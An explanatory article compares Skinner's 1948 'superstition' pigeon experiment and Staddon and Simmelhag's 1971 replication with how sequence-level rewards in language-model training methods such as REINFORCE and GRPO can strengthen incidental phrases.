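# Superstitious conditioning and rewards for whole sequences in language-model training

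## What do contiguity and contingency mean, and how is a language model rewarded?

In superstitious conditioning, a reward strengthens a behaviour even though the reward did not depend on it. The idea goes back to 1948, when the psychologist B. F. Skinner, in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*, described hungry pigeons that developed odd, repetitive movements while a clock delivered food regardless of what they did. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also learn partly from reward. The model writes an answer, a scorer rates it, and a training rule makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Often the whole answer gets one score, and the rule applies it to every word, including words that contributed nothing. If a model opens with "Great question!" and then gets a sum right, the rule rewards that phrase too. Language models use some words and phrases far more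 often than the context calls for, and they may have acquired some of these habits in the way Skinner thought his pigeons acquired their rituals.

### Contiguity and contingency

A reinforcer is anything that makes a behaviour more likely in future when it follows that behaviour. For example, a hungry pigeon that gets food after pecking a disc will peck the disc more. In most experiments, the animal gets food only if it performs the required behaviour. Under response-independent reward, it gets food regardless of what it does, for example because a clock opens the food tray every fifteen seconds.

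Contiguity means that a behaviour and a reward occur together, which for a pigeon means close together in time. Contingency means that the reward is more likely, or less likely, with the behaviour than without it. *Information, certainty, and learning* (Harris and Gallistel, 2026), a study of conditioning in rats, reports a wide consensus that both matter. Animals learn sooner when the reward follows closely, and they learn better when it comes reliably with the behaviour and is absent otherwise. The words were used more loosely in older literature. Skinner opened his 1948 paper by remarking that to call a reward contingent on a response "may mean nothing more than that it follows the response", which is contiguity in the sense used here.

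Pedestrian crossings show how contiguity can occur without contingency. In the early 2000s, according to the design programme 99% Invisible, New York City officials admitted that most of the city's crosswalk buttons had no connection to the traffic lights. A timer changes the light. But as Popular Science's *3 buttons that don’t actually do anything* points out, a person who presses the button and then sees the light change will naturally assume that the press worked. Suppose a commuter uses such a crossing a hundred times and records each time whether she pressed the button and whether the light changed within thirty seconds. The counts below are invented.

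| | Light changed within 30 seconds | Light did not change within 30 seconds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She pressed the button | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| She did not press it | 12 | 8 | 20 |

The standard measure of contingency is ΔP ("delta P"), the probability of the reward given the behaviour minus its probability without the behaviour. The light changed after 48 of 80 presses, a probability of 0.6, and 12 times out of 20 without a press, also 0.6. ΔP is therefore 0, and pressing the button has no effect on the light.

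The commuter may well believe that the button works, because she can remember 48 occasions when the light turned green just after a press and only 12 when it changed without one. All 48 are cases of contiguity, but no number of such cases can show whether the button works without the bottom row, which records what happens when nobody presses. If the button had worked, the light might have changed after 72 of the 80 presses, and ΔP would have been 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. ΔP ranges from +1, when the reward always comes with the behaviour and never without it, to −1, when the behaviour reliably prevents the reward.

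*Illusions of causality* (Matute, Blanco and colleagues, 2015) applies the same arithmetic to a fictitious pill, in an example where 80% of patients recover whether or not they take it. The paper sums up the mistaken inference as "I take the pill. I happen to feel better. Therefore, it works." Looking at cases without the pill or the button press corrects the mistake. WHYY's *Streetsplainer*, a column from Philadelphia's public broadcaster, describes an essayist who did this by timing the city's lights with and without pushing the button.

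Psychologists call this general problem the assignment of credit. When a reward arrives, several things have just happened, and the learner has to credit one or more of them. Animals often do this better than the commuter. *Reconceptualized Associative Learning* explains that when food is equally frequent with and without a signal, animals credit their surroundings rather than the signal. That result makes Skinner's pigeons more puzzling, because food delivered at fixed times should have taught them about the cage and nothing about their own movements.

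### From a sampled word to a changed probability

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. This repeats until the software draws a token that marks the end. The user's text is called the prompt, and the model's whole output is called a completion. Because each token is drawn at random, the same prompt can produce many different completions, some right and some wrong. Reward training depends on this variety because it compares different completions.

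In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, each token a language model chooses counts as an action. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) explain in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is awkward because the model takes many actions but receives a single reward at the very end. When a pigeon gets a grain of food after a few seconds of movement, only a few movements could have earned it, whereas a completion may run to a thousand tokens or more before it receives a score.

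When a program can check the result, as with a sum or a piece of code, the score is typically 1 for a correct completion and 0 for an incorrect one. No such check exists for a letter of condolence, so developers build a reward model, a second model that scores the first model's outputs. They show people pairs of completions, ask which is better, and train the reward model to give higher scores to the preferred completions. They then freeze the reward model and use it to score new completions that no person has read. Both methods produce a sequence-level reward, a single number for a whole completion.

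Training then uses this number to change the model, usually with a policy gradient (the "policy" is the model being trained). For each token the model sampled, one can calculate how to adjust the model's internal settings to make that token slightly more likely in the same place next time. A policy-gradient rule makes that adjustment in proportion to the reward that followed, so a positive reward makes the token more likely and a negative reward makes it less likely. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes training as repeating this cycle of sampling, scoring and adjusting, often over thousands or millions of batches of completions.

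One early rule of this kind is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams introduced in 1992 in *Simple statistical gradient-following algorithms for connectionist reinforcement learning*. The name stands for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor X Offset Reinforcement X Characteristic Eligibility". The nonnegative factor is the step size. The characteristic eligibility links the reward to the settings that produced the action. The offset reinforcement is the reward minus some value, and this subtraction is important to the comparison with pigeons.

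The rule subtracts the baseline, which is the reward to expect anyway, and the result is called the advantage. On a question that the model answers correctly nine times out of ten, the baseline is 0.9, so a right answer, which scores 1, has an advantage of only 0.1, and a wrong one has an advantage of −0.9. On a question that the model almost always gets wrong, a right answer has an advantage close to 1. Lambert explains that subtracting the baseline makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction. It also compares what happened with what would have happened regardless, which the commuter neglected to do. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (Cesarano, 2026), a theoretical paper on teaching methods for autistic learners, connects this comparison to contingency by showing that in one standard model of learning, and under certain assumptions, the average update is proportional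 to ΔP.

An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, estimates the baseline by training an additional model to predict the reward from each point in the text, so different tokens in one completion can receive different advantages. The additional model is typically about as large as the one in training, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a less demanding method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several completions of the same question (64 in the paper's main experiment) and uses their average score as the baseline. It subtracts this average from each completion's score, divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores (a measure of their spread), and gives the result to every token in that completion.

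If two completions in a group of four are right and score 1, and two are wrong and score 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right completion gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets −1. Every token in a right completion gets that +1, including the digits of the answer, the working, the commas and any "Great question!" at the start. Contiguity for a language model therefore depends on whether a token belongs to the rewarded output, and has little to do with time. A greeting a thousand tokens before the answer is as contiguous with the reward as the answer itself.

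Engineers choose to share the score out evenly because it is simple. *DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring each step of the reasoning separately, because one score at the end might not be enough for complex problems. Even so, GRPO-type methods have become widely used for tasks with checkable answers, and Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, attribute this to their simplicity.

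### Chance, a biased scorer or an existing tendency

Suppose that after reward training a model uses some incidental feature, such as a greeting, a particular adjective or bulleted lists, much more often than before. A feature is incidental if it doesn't improve the response. If a model learns to write "let me check that" and the checking that follows catches its mistakes, the phrase isn't incidental, and learning it isn't superstitious, because the reward depended on it at least indirectly. There are at least three explanations for why an incidental feature becomes more common, and they have quite different implications.

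One explanation is chance. If exactly one of the four completions, a right one, opens with "Great question!", then all the completions with the greeting are right (one of one) and a third of those without it are right (one of three), so ΔP is about 0.67. The greeting has no effect on arithmetic, and over enough completions ΔP would settle at zero. But the update uses only these four completions, and it makes the greeting more likely. Lambert notes that the estimates behind policy-gradient updates are noisy because they often rest on a small set of completions, and that the noise is worse when most scores are 0 or 1. Of the three explanations, this is the closest to what Skinner proposed. However, in another group the greeting will appear in a wrong answer, and the update will make it less likely again. Chance can produce a lasting habit only if these accidents add up instead of cancelling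 out.

The scorer may also be biased. A reward model learns from human choices, so if people tended to choose longer or politer answers, it may score such answers higher even where the extra length or politeness is of no use. Lambert describes the reward signal as "at best a proxy objective" and lists a bias towards length among the known problems of training on human preferences. Even if nobody intended the bias, the language model's reward did depend on the feature, so ΔP was above zero and the language model learned a real contingency. Calling the result a superstition would misplace the error, which is in the scoring.

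Finally, the feature may have been likely from the start. Before reward training, a model has learned from a large body of text and usually from example conversations. If it opens 60 of 64 answers with the same greeting, nearly all the right answers and nearly all the wrong ones contain it. Contiguity with reward is then close to total, but ΔP may be zero. Whether training amplifies such a tendency seems to depend on the training rule. When Cheng and colleagues trained on successful completions alone, the increases in probability went mostly to formatting and other template tokens, while standard GRPO shifted them towards words involved in the reasoning. This case is harder to classify because, although the reward doesn't depend on the greeting, just as it didn't depend on the pigeons' movements, the greeting came from the model's earlier training and not from coincidence.

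Chance, a biased scorer and an existing tendency in the model can all produce the same habit, so the habit alone is weak evidence for any of them. If chance is responsible, repeating the training with different random draws should produce different habits, and some incidental features should become rarer. If the scorer is biased, the same feature should become more common in every run that uses that scorer and should stop increasing when the scorer changes. An existing tendency should be measurable before the model receives any reward. The explanations can also combine, because a biased scorer has more opportunities to reward a phrase that is already common, and a chance increase early in training could give it more opportunities to reward a rare one.

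## What did Skinner see his pigeons do in 1948?

Skinner published the experiment in April 1948, in a five-page paper in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology*, while he was at Indiana University. He began by claiming that whenever an experimenter gives food to a hungry animal, the food must condition some behaviour, even if the experimenter has paid no attention to what the animal is doing. To demonstrate this, he used a clock to deliver food regardless of the animal's behaviour.

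Skinner kept pigeons constantly hungry by holding them at 75 per cent of their well-fed weight, and put each one in an experimental cage for a few minutes a day. At regular intervals, a clock set off a mechanism that swung a food hopper into reach, held it there for five seconds while the bird ate, and withdrew it. Skinner did not list the interval for each bird, but in his discussion he mostly assumed food every 15 seconds.

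### Six birds and five movements

Six of the eight birds developed a movement so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when they counted it. One bird turned counter-clockwise about the cage, two or three times between feedings. Another repeatedly thrust its head into one of the upper corners. A third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar with it. Two birds stretched the head forward and swung it like a pendulum, sharply from right to left and then more slowly back. The body followed the head, and when the swing was large the bird took a few steps. The sixth bird made incomplete pecking or brushing movements towards the floor without touching it. Skinner found no clearly marked response in the other two birds.

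The birds repeated these movements rapidly, typically five or six times in 15 seconds. Each bird except the turning one almost always performed its movement in the same part of the cage, usually facing some feature of it. Skinner concluded that the food had conditioned the birds to respond to something in their surroundings, not merely to perform a series of movements. He also reported that none of the movements had appeared in any noticeable strength while the birds were getting used to the cage, or at any other time before the regular feedings began. This is his main evidence that the feedings caused the movements in most of the birds, though he gave it in one sentence, without counts.

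Skinner was fairly cautious about the word "superstition" in his title. The experiment "might be said to demonstrate a sort of superstition", he wrote, because the bird behaves as if its movement brought the food. He made no claim about what a pigeon believes. The food would have come as often if the bird had done nothing or, as he corrected himself, something else.

### How a coincidence grows into a habit

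Skinner thought the process was usually obvious. A pigeon is always doing something when the food hopper appears. If it is turning left, food closely follows the turn, so the bird tends to turn left again. It is then more likely to be turning left when the hopper next appears, which strengthens the turn further. *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior* (Timberlake and Lucas, 1985) describes this as a positive feedback loop, in which each accidental pairing raises the probability of the next.

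Extinction, the weakening of a learned behaviour when no reward follows it, works against the loop. The pigeon makes many turns without getting food, and sometimes the food arrives while it is doing something else. Skinner acknowledged both facts, but he argued that if the next feeding came soon enough, the habit would gain more strength than it lost and would become strong.

Skinner expected short intervals between feedings to work better than long ones, partly because a pigeon's behaviour becomes more varied as time passes after a meal. He imagined a hundred photographs, each taken two seconds after the food hopper withdrew. They would all show much the same scene, with the bird near the hopper and probably facing the wall where it had disappeared or turning to one side. A hundred photographs taken after ten seconds would show the bird in various parts of the cage, responding to many different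 things. An early feeding is therefore more likely to strengthen the same movement as the previous one did. If the interval were extremely short, Skinner expected the bird simply to hold its head towards the opening where the hopper had been.

A longer wait also leaves time for more unrewarded movements, and therefore for more extinction. Skinner gave no figures for this, so the ones here are invented. Suppose a movement gains 10 units of strength when it coincides with food and loses 1 unit each time it does not. If a bird makes the movement six times in 15 seconds, the last time just as the food arrives, the movement gains 10 units and loses 5, so the habit grows. At the same pace over a minute, the bird makes the movement 24 times. The movement then gains 10 units and loses 23, and the habit dies out.

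At this level of hunger, 15 seconds was a very effective interval and one minute was much less so. Skinner expected the effective interval to vary with hunger and probably with species, because it depends on how fast an animal learns and how fast extinction proceeds. Short intervals seem to have been needed mainly to start a habit. Once a response existed, he could lengthen the interval, in one case to two minutes, and the bird kept responding at a high rate with no sign of weakening. The simple arithmetic above would not predict this, and Skinner did not explain why an established habit should survive much longer intervals than a new one.

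### The hopping bird

Skinner gave a detailed record for only one pigeon, which he observed for many hours with food once a minute. At first the bird moved its head sharply from the middle to the left. The movement became more energetic until the whole body turned left and the bird took a step or two. After many hours the main feature was a well-defined hop from the right foot to the left, with the head and body still turning left. The feedback loop is consistent with this drift, because food may coincide with a slightly more vigorous version of a movement and strengthen that version instead.

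Hops are easier for a machine to count than head movements, so Skinner put the hopping bird on a large tambour, a shallow drum with a flexible skin, connected to a smaller one that closed an electrical contact at each step. He checked the count by watching the bird while he listened to the recorder. The bird could also hear the recorder, but the sound had no connection with the feedings. According to Skinner, the record resembled in every respect that of a pigeon whose food at regular intervals depends on a chosen response. The bird did nothing immediately after eating. After 10, 15 or even 20 seconds, it began to hop rapidly and continued until the food came.

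Skinner then turned off the clock, so no food came. The bird hopped more than 10,000 more times before it was making few or no hops in 10 or 15 minutes. When the record had been essentially flat for 20 minutes, he restarted the clock, and food again came once a minute regardless of what the bird did. The first feeding had a slight effect and the second a greater one, and the bird returned smoothly to its earlier rate of hopping.

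Skinner extinguished the hop a second time and restarted the clock. The bird began walking about the cage instead, and the hop never reappeared. Skinner remarked that he could not have brought the hop back deliberately without making the food depend on it.

The hopping bird is better evidence than the others that the feedings maintained the behaviour, because the hop faded when they stopped and returned when they resumed. The bird's later change to walking fits Skinner's view that the particular movement is an accident. His mechanism explains less well why hopping began to recover as soon as the feedings resumed. The bird was barely hopping by then, so the first feeding was unlikely to coincide with a hop. Perhaps it did, or food may be able to revive an old habit even when it doesn't come right after the movement. Skinner did not report what the bird was doing when that first feeding came.

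### "The temporal relation only"

Skinner concluded from these birds that conditioning takes place "presumably because of the temporal relation only", meaning the order of the response and the reward and how close together they come. In most training, a mechanism or person links the two, as when a lever opens the hopper or a trainer hands over a biscuit. On Skinner's view, this link (contingency) matters only because it makes the reward closely follow the behaviour (contiguity), so a clock that happens to produce the same sequence will have the same effect.

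Skinner thought that people acquire rituals for changing their luck at cards in a similar way. A few accidental successes are enough to establish a ritual, which then survives many failures. He also expected accidental conditioning in other pigeon experiments. A signal that food is available becomes rewarding itself, so an experimenter who keeps presenting one may unintentionally condition the bird to twist, flap its wings or peck near the signal. In most of that work the signals came a minute apart and many of the odd responses were short-lived, which fits his view about long intervals.

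Towards the end of the paper, however, Skinner wrote that it was "perhaps not quite correct" to say that there had been no contingency beforehand. A pigeon's behaviour after a meal follows a fairly uniform sequence, so certain movements tend to occur about 15 seconds later. Feeding the bird every 15 seconds therefore in effect rewards that limited set of movements. Once one of them has become stronger, the feeding rewards an even narrower set. Skinner called the result "an over-all net contingency".

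The hopping bird's record can be used to roughly estimate the size of such a contingency. Suppose the bird waited 20 seconds after each meal and then hopped continuously for the remaining 40. Food arrived in one of the 40 seconds with hopping, a probability of 0.025, and in none of the 20 seconds without it. Counted second by second, ΔP is 0.025, which is small but above zero. Counted minute by minute, there is no contingency. The food would have come at the same moment if the bird had stood still. Hopping and food go together because the clock determines when the food comes and the bird times its hopping by the last meal.

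Skinner also compared the pigeons with a bowler who twists his arm and shoulder after he releases the ball. The twist has no effect on the ball, but it resembles movements that do steer a ball while it is still in the hand, so its form isn't arbitrary. Skinner thought the pigeons' movements had no such source, and his evidence was that different birds did different things. A later review, *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*, lists this variety among his main arguments, since it suggested the movements were not simply typical of the species.

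This argument is rather weak with only six birds. Two of them made the same pendulum motion, and another made incomplete pecks, which are not arbitrary movements for a pigeon about to eat grain. Skinner was still investigating whether pigeons have unlearned behaviour suited to producing particular effects on their environment, and later researchers proposed that regular feeding brings out such behaviour without any accidental reward.

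### What Skinner did not record

Skinner's explanation depends on what each bird was doing at the instant food arrived. The natural test is to record each bird's movements second by second from the first feeding, then check whether the movement that preceded the early feedings is the one that became more common. Skinner published no such record. His machine counted the steps of one bird, and only after the stepping was well established, so it did not record the learning he wanted to explain.

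Skinner summarized the other birds' behavior in words, often leaving its timing unclear. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, judged that the hopping occurred late in the interval because it continued until the food came. They suggested that in other cases Skinner may have seen behavior that occurs earlier, when food is not yet due. A movement that stops well before the food arrives is unlikely to be rewarded by accident, so this uncertainty affects most of his evidence.

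Skinner also had no separate comparison condition. He could have left some equally hungry birds in the cage without food to see which movements they made anyway, fed others at irregular times, or made them peck for the food. Staddon and Simmelhag point out that he used only fixed intervals. He did remark that the movements were not noticeable before the feedings began, but this is an informal before-and-after comparison. Switching the clock off and on for the hopping bird is a better comparison, but it covers only one animal.

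Skinner also left out several basic details. In their table of his method, Timberlake and Lucas put question marks against the size of the cage, the birds' previous experience and the number of sessions, which they guessed to be one or two. Steele (2019), in the encyclopedia entry *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, lists the exact time intervals and the method of identifying responses as missing too. If the guess about sessions is right, most of the birds developed their movements within about 40 feedings, since a five-minute session with food every 15 seconds contains about 20. Skinner did not report whether those movements lasted.

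Despite these gaps, the paper became a classic, and the American Psychological Association reprinted it in 1992 to mark the association's centenary. According to Staddon and Simmelhag, several laboratories quickly repeated the observations, but the result seemed so simple and the explanation so plausible that this discouraged further study. Skinner later wrote that he was "quite sure" of what he had seen and had often repeated it as a lecture demonstration (*Upon Further Reflection*, extract from the B. F. Skinner Foundation). Staddon (2020), in *The Role of Theory in Behavior Analysis*, agrees that the behaviour is real but holds that second-by-second recordings showed Skinner's explanation to be wrong.

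## What did Staddon and Simmelhag find when they repeated the experiment?

The second-by-second recordings come from an experiment that Staddon and Simmelhag published in 1971. Virginia Simmelhag had begun the work for a master's degree at the University of Toronto. Two sets of results had made them doubt that accidental reward explained Skinner's rituals. Pigeons that have to wait several seconds before a response can earn food often pace or turn in circles during the wait, although food never comes right after the pacing. Pigeons also peck when food doesn't depend on it. In 1968, Brown and Jenkins lit a disc on the wall for a few seconds before each feeding, and hungry pigeons began to peck the disc, usually within a hundred feedings. Williams and Williams then made each peck turn off the light and cancel the feeding, and their birds kept pecking.

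Accidental reward is a poor explanation for a movement that food never follows, and a worse one for a movement that prevents food. Staddon and Simmelhag suspected that Skinner had seen both restless waiting and anticipation of food, and had attributed both to accidental reward.

### Six pigeons and sixteen kinds of behaviour

Staddon and Simmelhag kept six pigeons at 80 per cent of their free-feeding weight and tested them daily. Each session ended after 64 feedings, and each feeding gave the bird two seconds at the grain. Two of the schedules delivered food regardless of what the bird did. The fixed schedule delivered it every 12 seconds, and the variable schedule delivered it at intervals that ranged from 3 to 21 seconds and averaged about 8. On a third schedule, used for comparison, food came only when the bird pecked a lit disc at least 12 seconds after the last feeding.

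Four birds received both response-independent schedules, two starting with the fixed one and two with the variable one. Two of the four then moved to the schedule that required a peck. Two other birds received only that schedule, so their pecking could not be left over from a period of free food.

Every bird first spent between 3 and 15 sessions in the chamber without food. Observations from these sessions were the basis for the first list of behaviours, which eventually had sixteen entries, including "Pecking floor" and "Beak to ceiling". Simmelhag recorded each behaviour with a button, pressing it once for every peck or quarter-turn and holding it down for a posture such as facing the food wall. Staddon and Simmelhag used this record to calculate how likely each behaviour was in each second after a feeding. Simmelhag was the only observer, so nobody independently checked the scoring, although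 a peck at a wall is hard to mistake for something else.

### An early part and a late part

After enough sessions, each bird's behavior between feedings fell into two parts. Late in the interval, the bird did one thing and usually kept doing it until the food came. Staddon and Simmelhag called this the terminal response. Earlier in the interval, the bird did several other things, which they called interim activities. Food rarely arrived during an interim activity.

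On the fixed schedule, the terminal response began six to eight seconds after the last feeding. In all four birds, it was pecking at the wall around the food opening, though they pecked at different spots and one, Bird 49, alternated its pecks with a rapid side-to-side shake of the head. The interim activities varied more from bird to bird. The most common were pecking the floor, turning in quarter circles, flapping the wings, side-stepping along the food wall, and wandering about with the beak against the ceiling.

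Each bird also performed its activities in a rigid order. It might skip one, but it never went back to an earlier one within the same interval. Most birds had three or four typical sequences, and for one bird these accounted for 183 of the 192 intervals in the last three sessions. The sequences varied most just after food and least just before it. This order developed with training. In the first three sessions, one bird performed 19 different sequences and another performed 25, and three of the four birds had no single terminal response.

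The birds seem to have learned when food was likely, and the variable schedule gave better evidence of this. It was a real contingency, because the time since the last feeding predicted the next one. The schedule's shortest interval was three seconds, and the birds squeezed their interim activities into the first two or three seconds after eating. The schedule also happened to contain no interval between 13 and 21 seconds. At about 14 seconds, when food could not come for a while, Bird 47 pecked less and briefly went back to turning in circles.

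Requiring a peck changed very little. Bird 47 went straight from free food every 12 seconds to having to peck for it, and its pattern of behaviour stayed almost the same. Many of its pecks at the disc were too weak to operate the switch. Bird 31 kept pecking the wall, but earlier in the interval, just before it started on the disc. Herrnstein had reported in 1966 that pigeons peck a disc more slowly when food does not depend on pecking. Staddon and Simmelhag counted pecks anywhere on the food wall and found no such difference. They concluded that requiring a peck may mainly determine where a pigeon pecks.

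This similarity alone is not evidence against Skinner's explanation, because his hopping bird also behaved like a pigeon that has to work for its food. Choosing between the explanations requires looking at how the terminal response developed.

### The behaviour that dropped out

In the first few sessions, three of the four birds spent more time with their heads in the food opening than doing anything else. This was also what they were most often doing when food arrived. In later sessions, they abruptly stopped and pecked at the wall instead.

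Staddon and Simmelhag published the full session-by-session record for Bird 49, which had never been in an experiment before. Steele reads the record as showing that, throughout its first seven sessions, this bird had its head in the opening more than 90 per cent of the time in the last two seconds of the interval. Those sessions contained 448 feedings, so the bird was probably in that position for about 400 of them. In the eighth session it switched to pecking the wall, which it had not done in any earlier session. The pecking was at nearly full strength from the start, and it remained the terminal response for as long as the bird received free food, another 66 sessions.

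The other birds started pecking at very different times. Bird 31 pecked in its first session. Bird 47 began in its 28th, after roughly 1,700 feedings. Bird 29 kept its head in the opening through 26 sessions of the variable schedule and began to peck in its twelfth session on the fixed schedule, after about 2,400 feedings in all. Once a bird started to peck, it never changed to another terminal response.

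Skinner's feedback loop should have firmly fixed Bird 49's habit of putting its head in the opening, because that behaviour had coincided with food about 400 times and pecking the wall never had. Instead, Bird 49 gave up the habit while food was still coming. Skinner's hopping bird, by contrast, hopped 10,000 more times after its food had stopped completely.

If Bird 49 first pecked the wall for some unrelated reason and food happened to follow, Skinner's loop could explain why the pecking lasted. It does not explain why pecking replaced the old behaviour, which the same loop had supported for seven sessions with far more coincidences. Extinction does not explain the change either. A bird that holds its head in the opening for several seconds spends most of that time unrewarded, but so does a bird that pecks a wall several times before each feeding. Something other than contiguity must have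 favoured pecking.

The comparison included only four birds, and Staddon and Simmelhag described the other birds' transitions only briefly, as similar to Bird 49's. Still, Skinner meant his explanation to apply to nearly any behaviour, so it is a serious problem for his explanation that three birds abandoned the behaviour with the most accidental rewards.

### Where behaviour comes from and what reward removes

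Staddon and Simmelhag based their alternative on an analogy with evolution. In natural selection, one process produces variation among animals and another eliminates the less successful variants. They proposed explaining learning with two sets of principles as well. Principles of variation determine what an animal does in a situation before reward has any effect, and principles of reinforcement determine which of those behaviours disappear.

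Staddon and Simmelhag listed six sources of variation, and called the list provisional. An animal may carry over habits from similar situations, respond to a signal for food much as it responds to food, or prepare for what is coming. Some behaviours tend to follow others in sequence, some serve to explore, and some are typical of the species in a given situation, such as digging in small rodents. The pigeon's past, species and surroundings make some behaviours much more likely than others, so "variation" here does not mean random movement. Skinner, by contrast, had compared shaping behaviour to sculpting a lump of clay.

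On this view, reward acts only by eliminating behaviours that are less closely correlated with it than others. If a trainer feeds a pigeon only for pecking, the other behaviours drop away and pecking is left. If food comes regardless of what the bird does, the schedule doesn't favour any behaviour over another, so an explanation has to come from variation. Staddon and Simmelhag compared Skinner's account to breeding white mice for twenty generations without selecting for colour, then attributing the last generation's white coats to "accidental selection" when the mice are white because the first ones were.

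They also thought that Skinner underestimated animals' ability to tell the changes they cause from the changes they do not. When a person turns her head, the image of the room sweeps across her eyes, but she does not see the room spin, because her visual system accounts for her own movement. Skinner's explanation requires that an animal have no such ability where food is concerned, even after hundreds of feedings. They allowed that one or a few coincidences might mislead an animal for a time, but they called accidental reinforcement "not a tenable" explanation of lasting behaviour.

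The idea of selection also fits extinction, the period after reward stops. An animal's behaviour usually becomes more varied then, just as a species tends to become more variable when selection relaxes. Staddon and Simmelhag had often seen pigeons in extinction return to responses learned earlier and since abandoned, though they could find only one published report of this, in porpoises.

Staddon and Simmelhag's evidence against Skinner's mechanism is much stronger than their evidence for their own, which is weakest at explaining the change that prompted it. Food came equally often whether Bird 49 pecked the wall or put its head in the opening, so a reward that only selects among behaviours would not have eliminated one more than the other. They therefore had to attribute the shift to pecking to variation. They suggested that eating movements might be especially prone to appear before food,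 or that something in the past of most pigeons favoured pecking "in ways that are presently unclear", which leaves the shift unexplained. They acknowledged that, without firm principles, a scheme like theirs could seem to explain "everything—and nothing", and that their claim about reward only eliminating behaviour was closer to a definition than to a finding.

### Is the pigeon just treating time as food?

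A simpler explanation for the pecking was stimulus substitution, in which an animal responds to a signal for food much as it does to the food itself. Pavlov's dogs salivated at a signal that regularly came before food. For Staddon and Simmelhag's pigeons, the signal would be the passage of time. Pigeons peck at grain, so they would also peck when about eight seconds had passed and grain was due.

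Staddon and Simmelhag agreed that this described most of their birds, but they rejected it as a general account. Until the schedule changed, Bird 29 kept its head in the opening instead of pecking the wall. Skinner and several other laboratories had seen behaviours other than pecking last for a long time under free feeding. Rachlin had got pigeons to peck a disc for relief from electric shock, and it is far from clear that shock makes pigeons peck as grain does. Substitution also does not explain why a pigeon should peck the wall when the food appears in the opening.

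Breland and Breland, who trained animals for a living, had described an even clearer exception. They taught one chicken to shoot a ball at a target for food, and it started to peck at the ball, as substitution predicts. Another had to stand on a platform for 15 seconds before it was fed, and it scratched vigorously at the floor while it waited. Scratching doesn't look like eating grain, but chickens scratch the ground to find food.

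By the end of the paper, Staddon and Simmelhag had replaced the fixed response with a state, or mood. Whatever best predicts food puts the animal in a food state, which makes many food-related behaviours more likely. The surroundings and the animal's history determine which one appears. A lit disc is a good target for pecking, so pigeons peck it quickly. A plain wall is a poorer target, which may be why these birds took longer to peck it. Timberlake and Lucas later found similar early and late classes of behaviour in their own pigeons, but none of the birds in their first experiment pecked the wall.

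Staddon and Simmelhag explained the interim activities separately. They proposed that when food is unlikely, the food state is suppressed and the states that belong to other needs become stronger. For example, hungry rats that receive pellets at intervals will drink enormous amounts of water between them, and will work hard for the water if it isn't free. This shift to other needs would be useful in the wild, where an animal that has learned that no food is coming should leave and do something else. In a cage it cannot leave, so it drinks, turns in circles or flaps its wings. Other experiments had shown that animals will learn a response that takes them out of the situation during this period, even if they lose some food by doing so, although only on schedules that required a certain number of responses for each feeding.

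They also proposed that frequent food strengthens both the terminal response and the interim activities. This could explain Skinner's finding that 15 seconds between feedings worked much better than a minute. He thought that longer waits allowed more extinction, but more frequent food might produce more vigorous behaviour in both parts of the interval, even without chance pairings of behaviour and food.

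### Skinner's reply

Skinner did not accept this. In a passage from *Upon Further Reflection* that the B. F. Skinner Foundation reproduces, he called the effect of accidental reward some of the best evidence for the power of conditioning, and suggested that Staddon and Simmelhag had perhaps challenged it for that reason. In another extract on the Foundation's site, he wrote that a hungry pigeon that gets food every twenty seconds will soon show "a food-getting ritual of unpredictable topography" (topography means the form of the movement). He argued that if feeding merely brought out what pigeons naturally do before food, an observer should be able to predict the ritual.

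In the 1971 experiment, the terminal response was nearly the same in every bird, while the interim activities varied, so it matters a great deal which part of the interval the rituals came from. Staddon and Simmelhag add that the interim activities can catch the eye far more than the terminal response does. In the first sessions in particular, a bird may jump, beat its wings violently or move its head and limbs in odd ways. An observer who wasn't timing the behavior could easily pick out the interim activities, see a different one in each bird, and conclude that the ritual was unpredictable.

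Timberlake and Lucas matched Skinner's descriptions to the 1971 categories. The table below gives their matches and adds when in the interval the 1971 birds showed each behaviour.

| Skinner's description | Nearest category in 1971 | When the 1971 birds did it |
|---|---|---|
| Turning about the cage (one bird) | Quarter circles | Early, as a common interim activity |
| Thrusting the head into an upper corner (one bird) | Beak to ceiling | Early, as a common interim activity |
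| Brushing or pecking towards the floor (one bird) | Pecking floor | Early, as a common interim activity |
| Swinging the head like a pendulum (two birds) | Head movements along the food wall | Not among the common interim activities |
| Tossing the head (one bird) | Dizzy motion | With pecking, in one bird |
| Hopping from foot to foot (the recorded bird) | Moving along the food wall | Early, as a common interim activity |

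Three of Skinner's six birds with clear rituals, the turner, the corner-thruster and the floor-brusher, therefore made movements that the later pigeons made mostly when food was not due. Skinner wrote only that the turning bird made two or three turns "between reinforcements", which could have been at any point in the 15 seconds. The other birds repeated their movements five or six times per interval. At about a second each, these would take up less than half of the interval, and they could have come in either half. If the movements stopped well before the food came, accidental reward did not maintain them. But the matches are loose. Skinner's brushing bird never touched the floor, and his corner-thruster kept to one corner, whereas the 1971 birds wandered about with their beaks against the ceiling.

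The hopping bird does not fit this explanation. Its hop most resembles an interim activity, but the bird kept hopping until the food came, which makes the hop a terminal response. The hop also lasted for many hours without giving way to pecking. Accidental reward therefore remains a possible explanation for the ritual of at least one of Skinner's birds. The behavior of the two pendulum birds and the head-tosser could fit either explanation.

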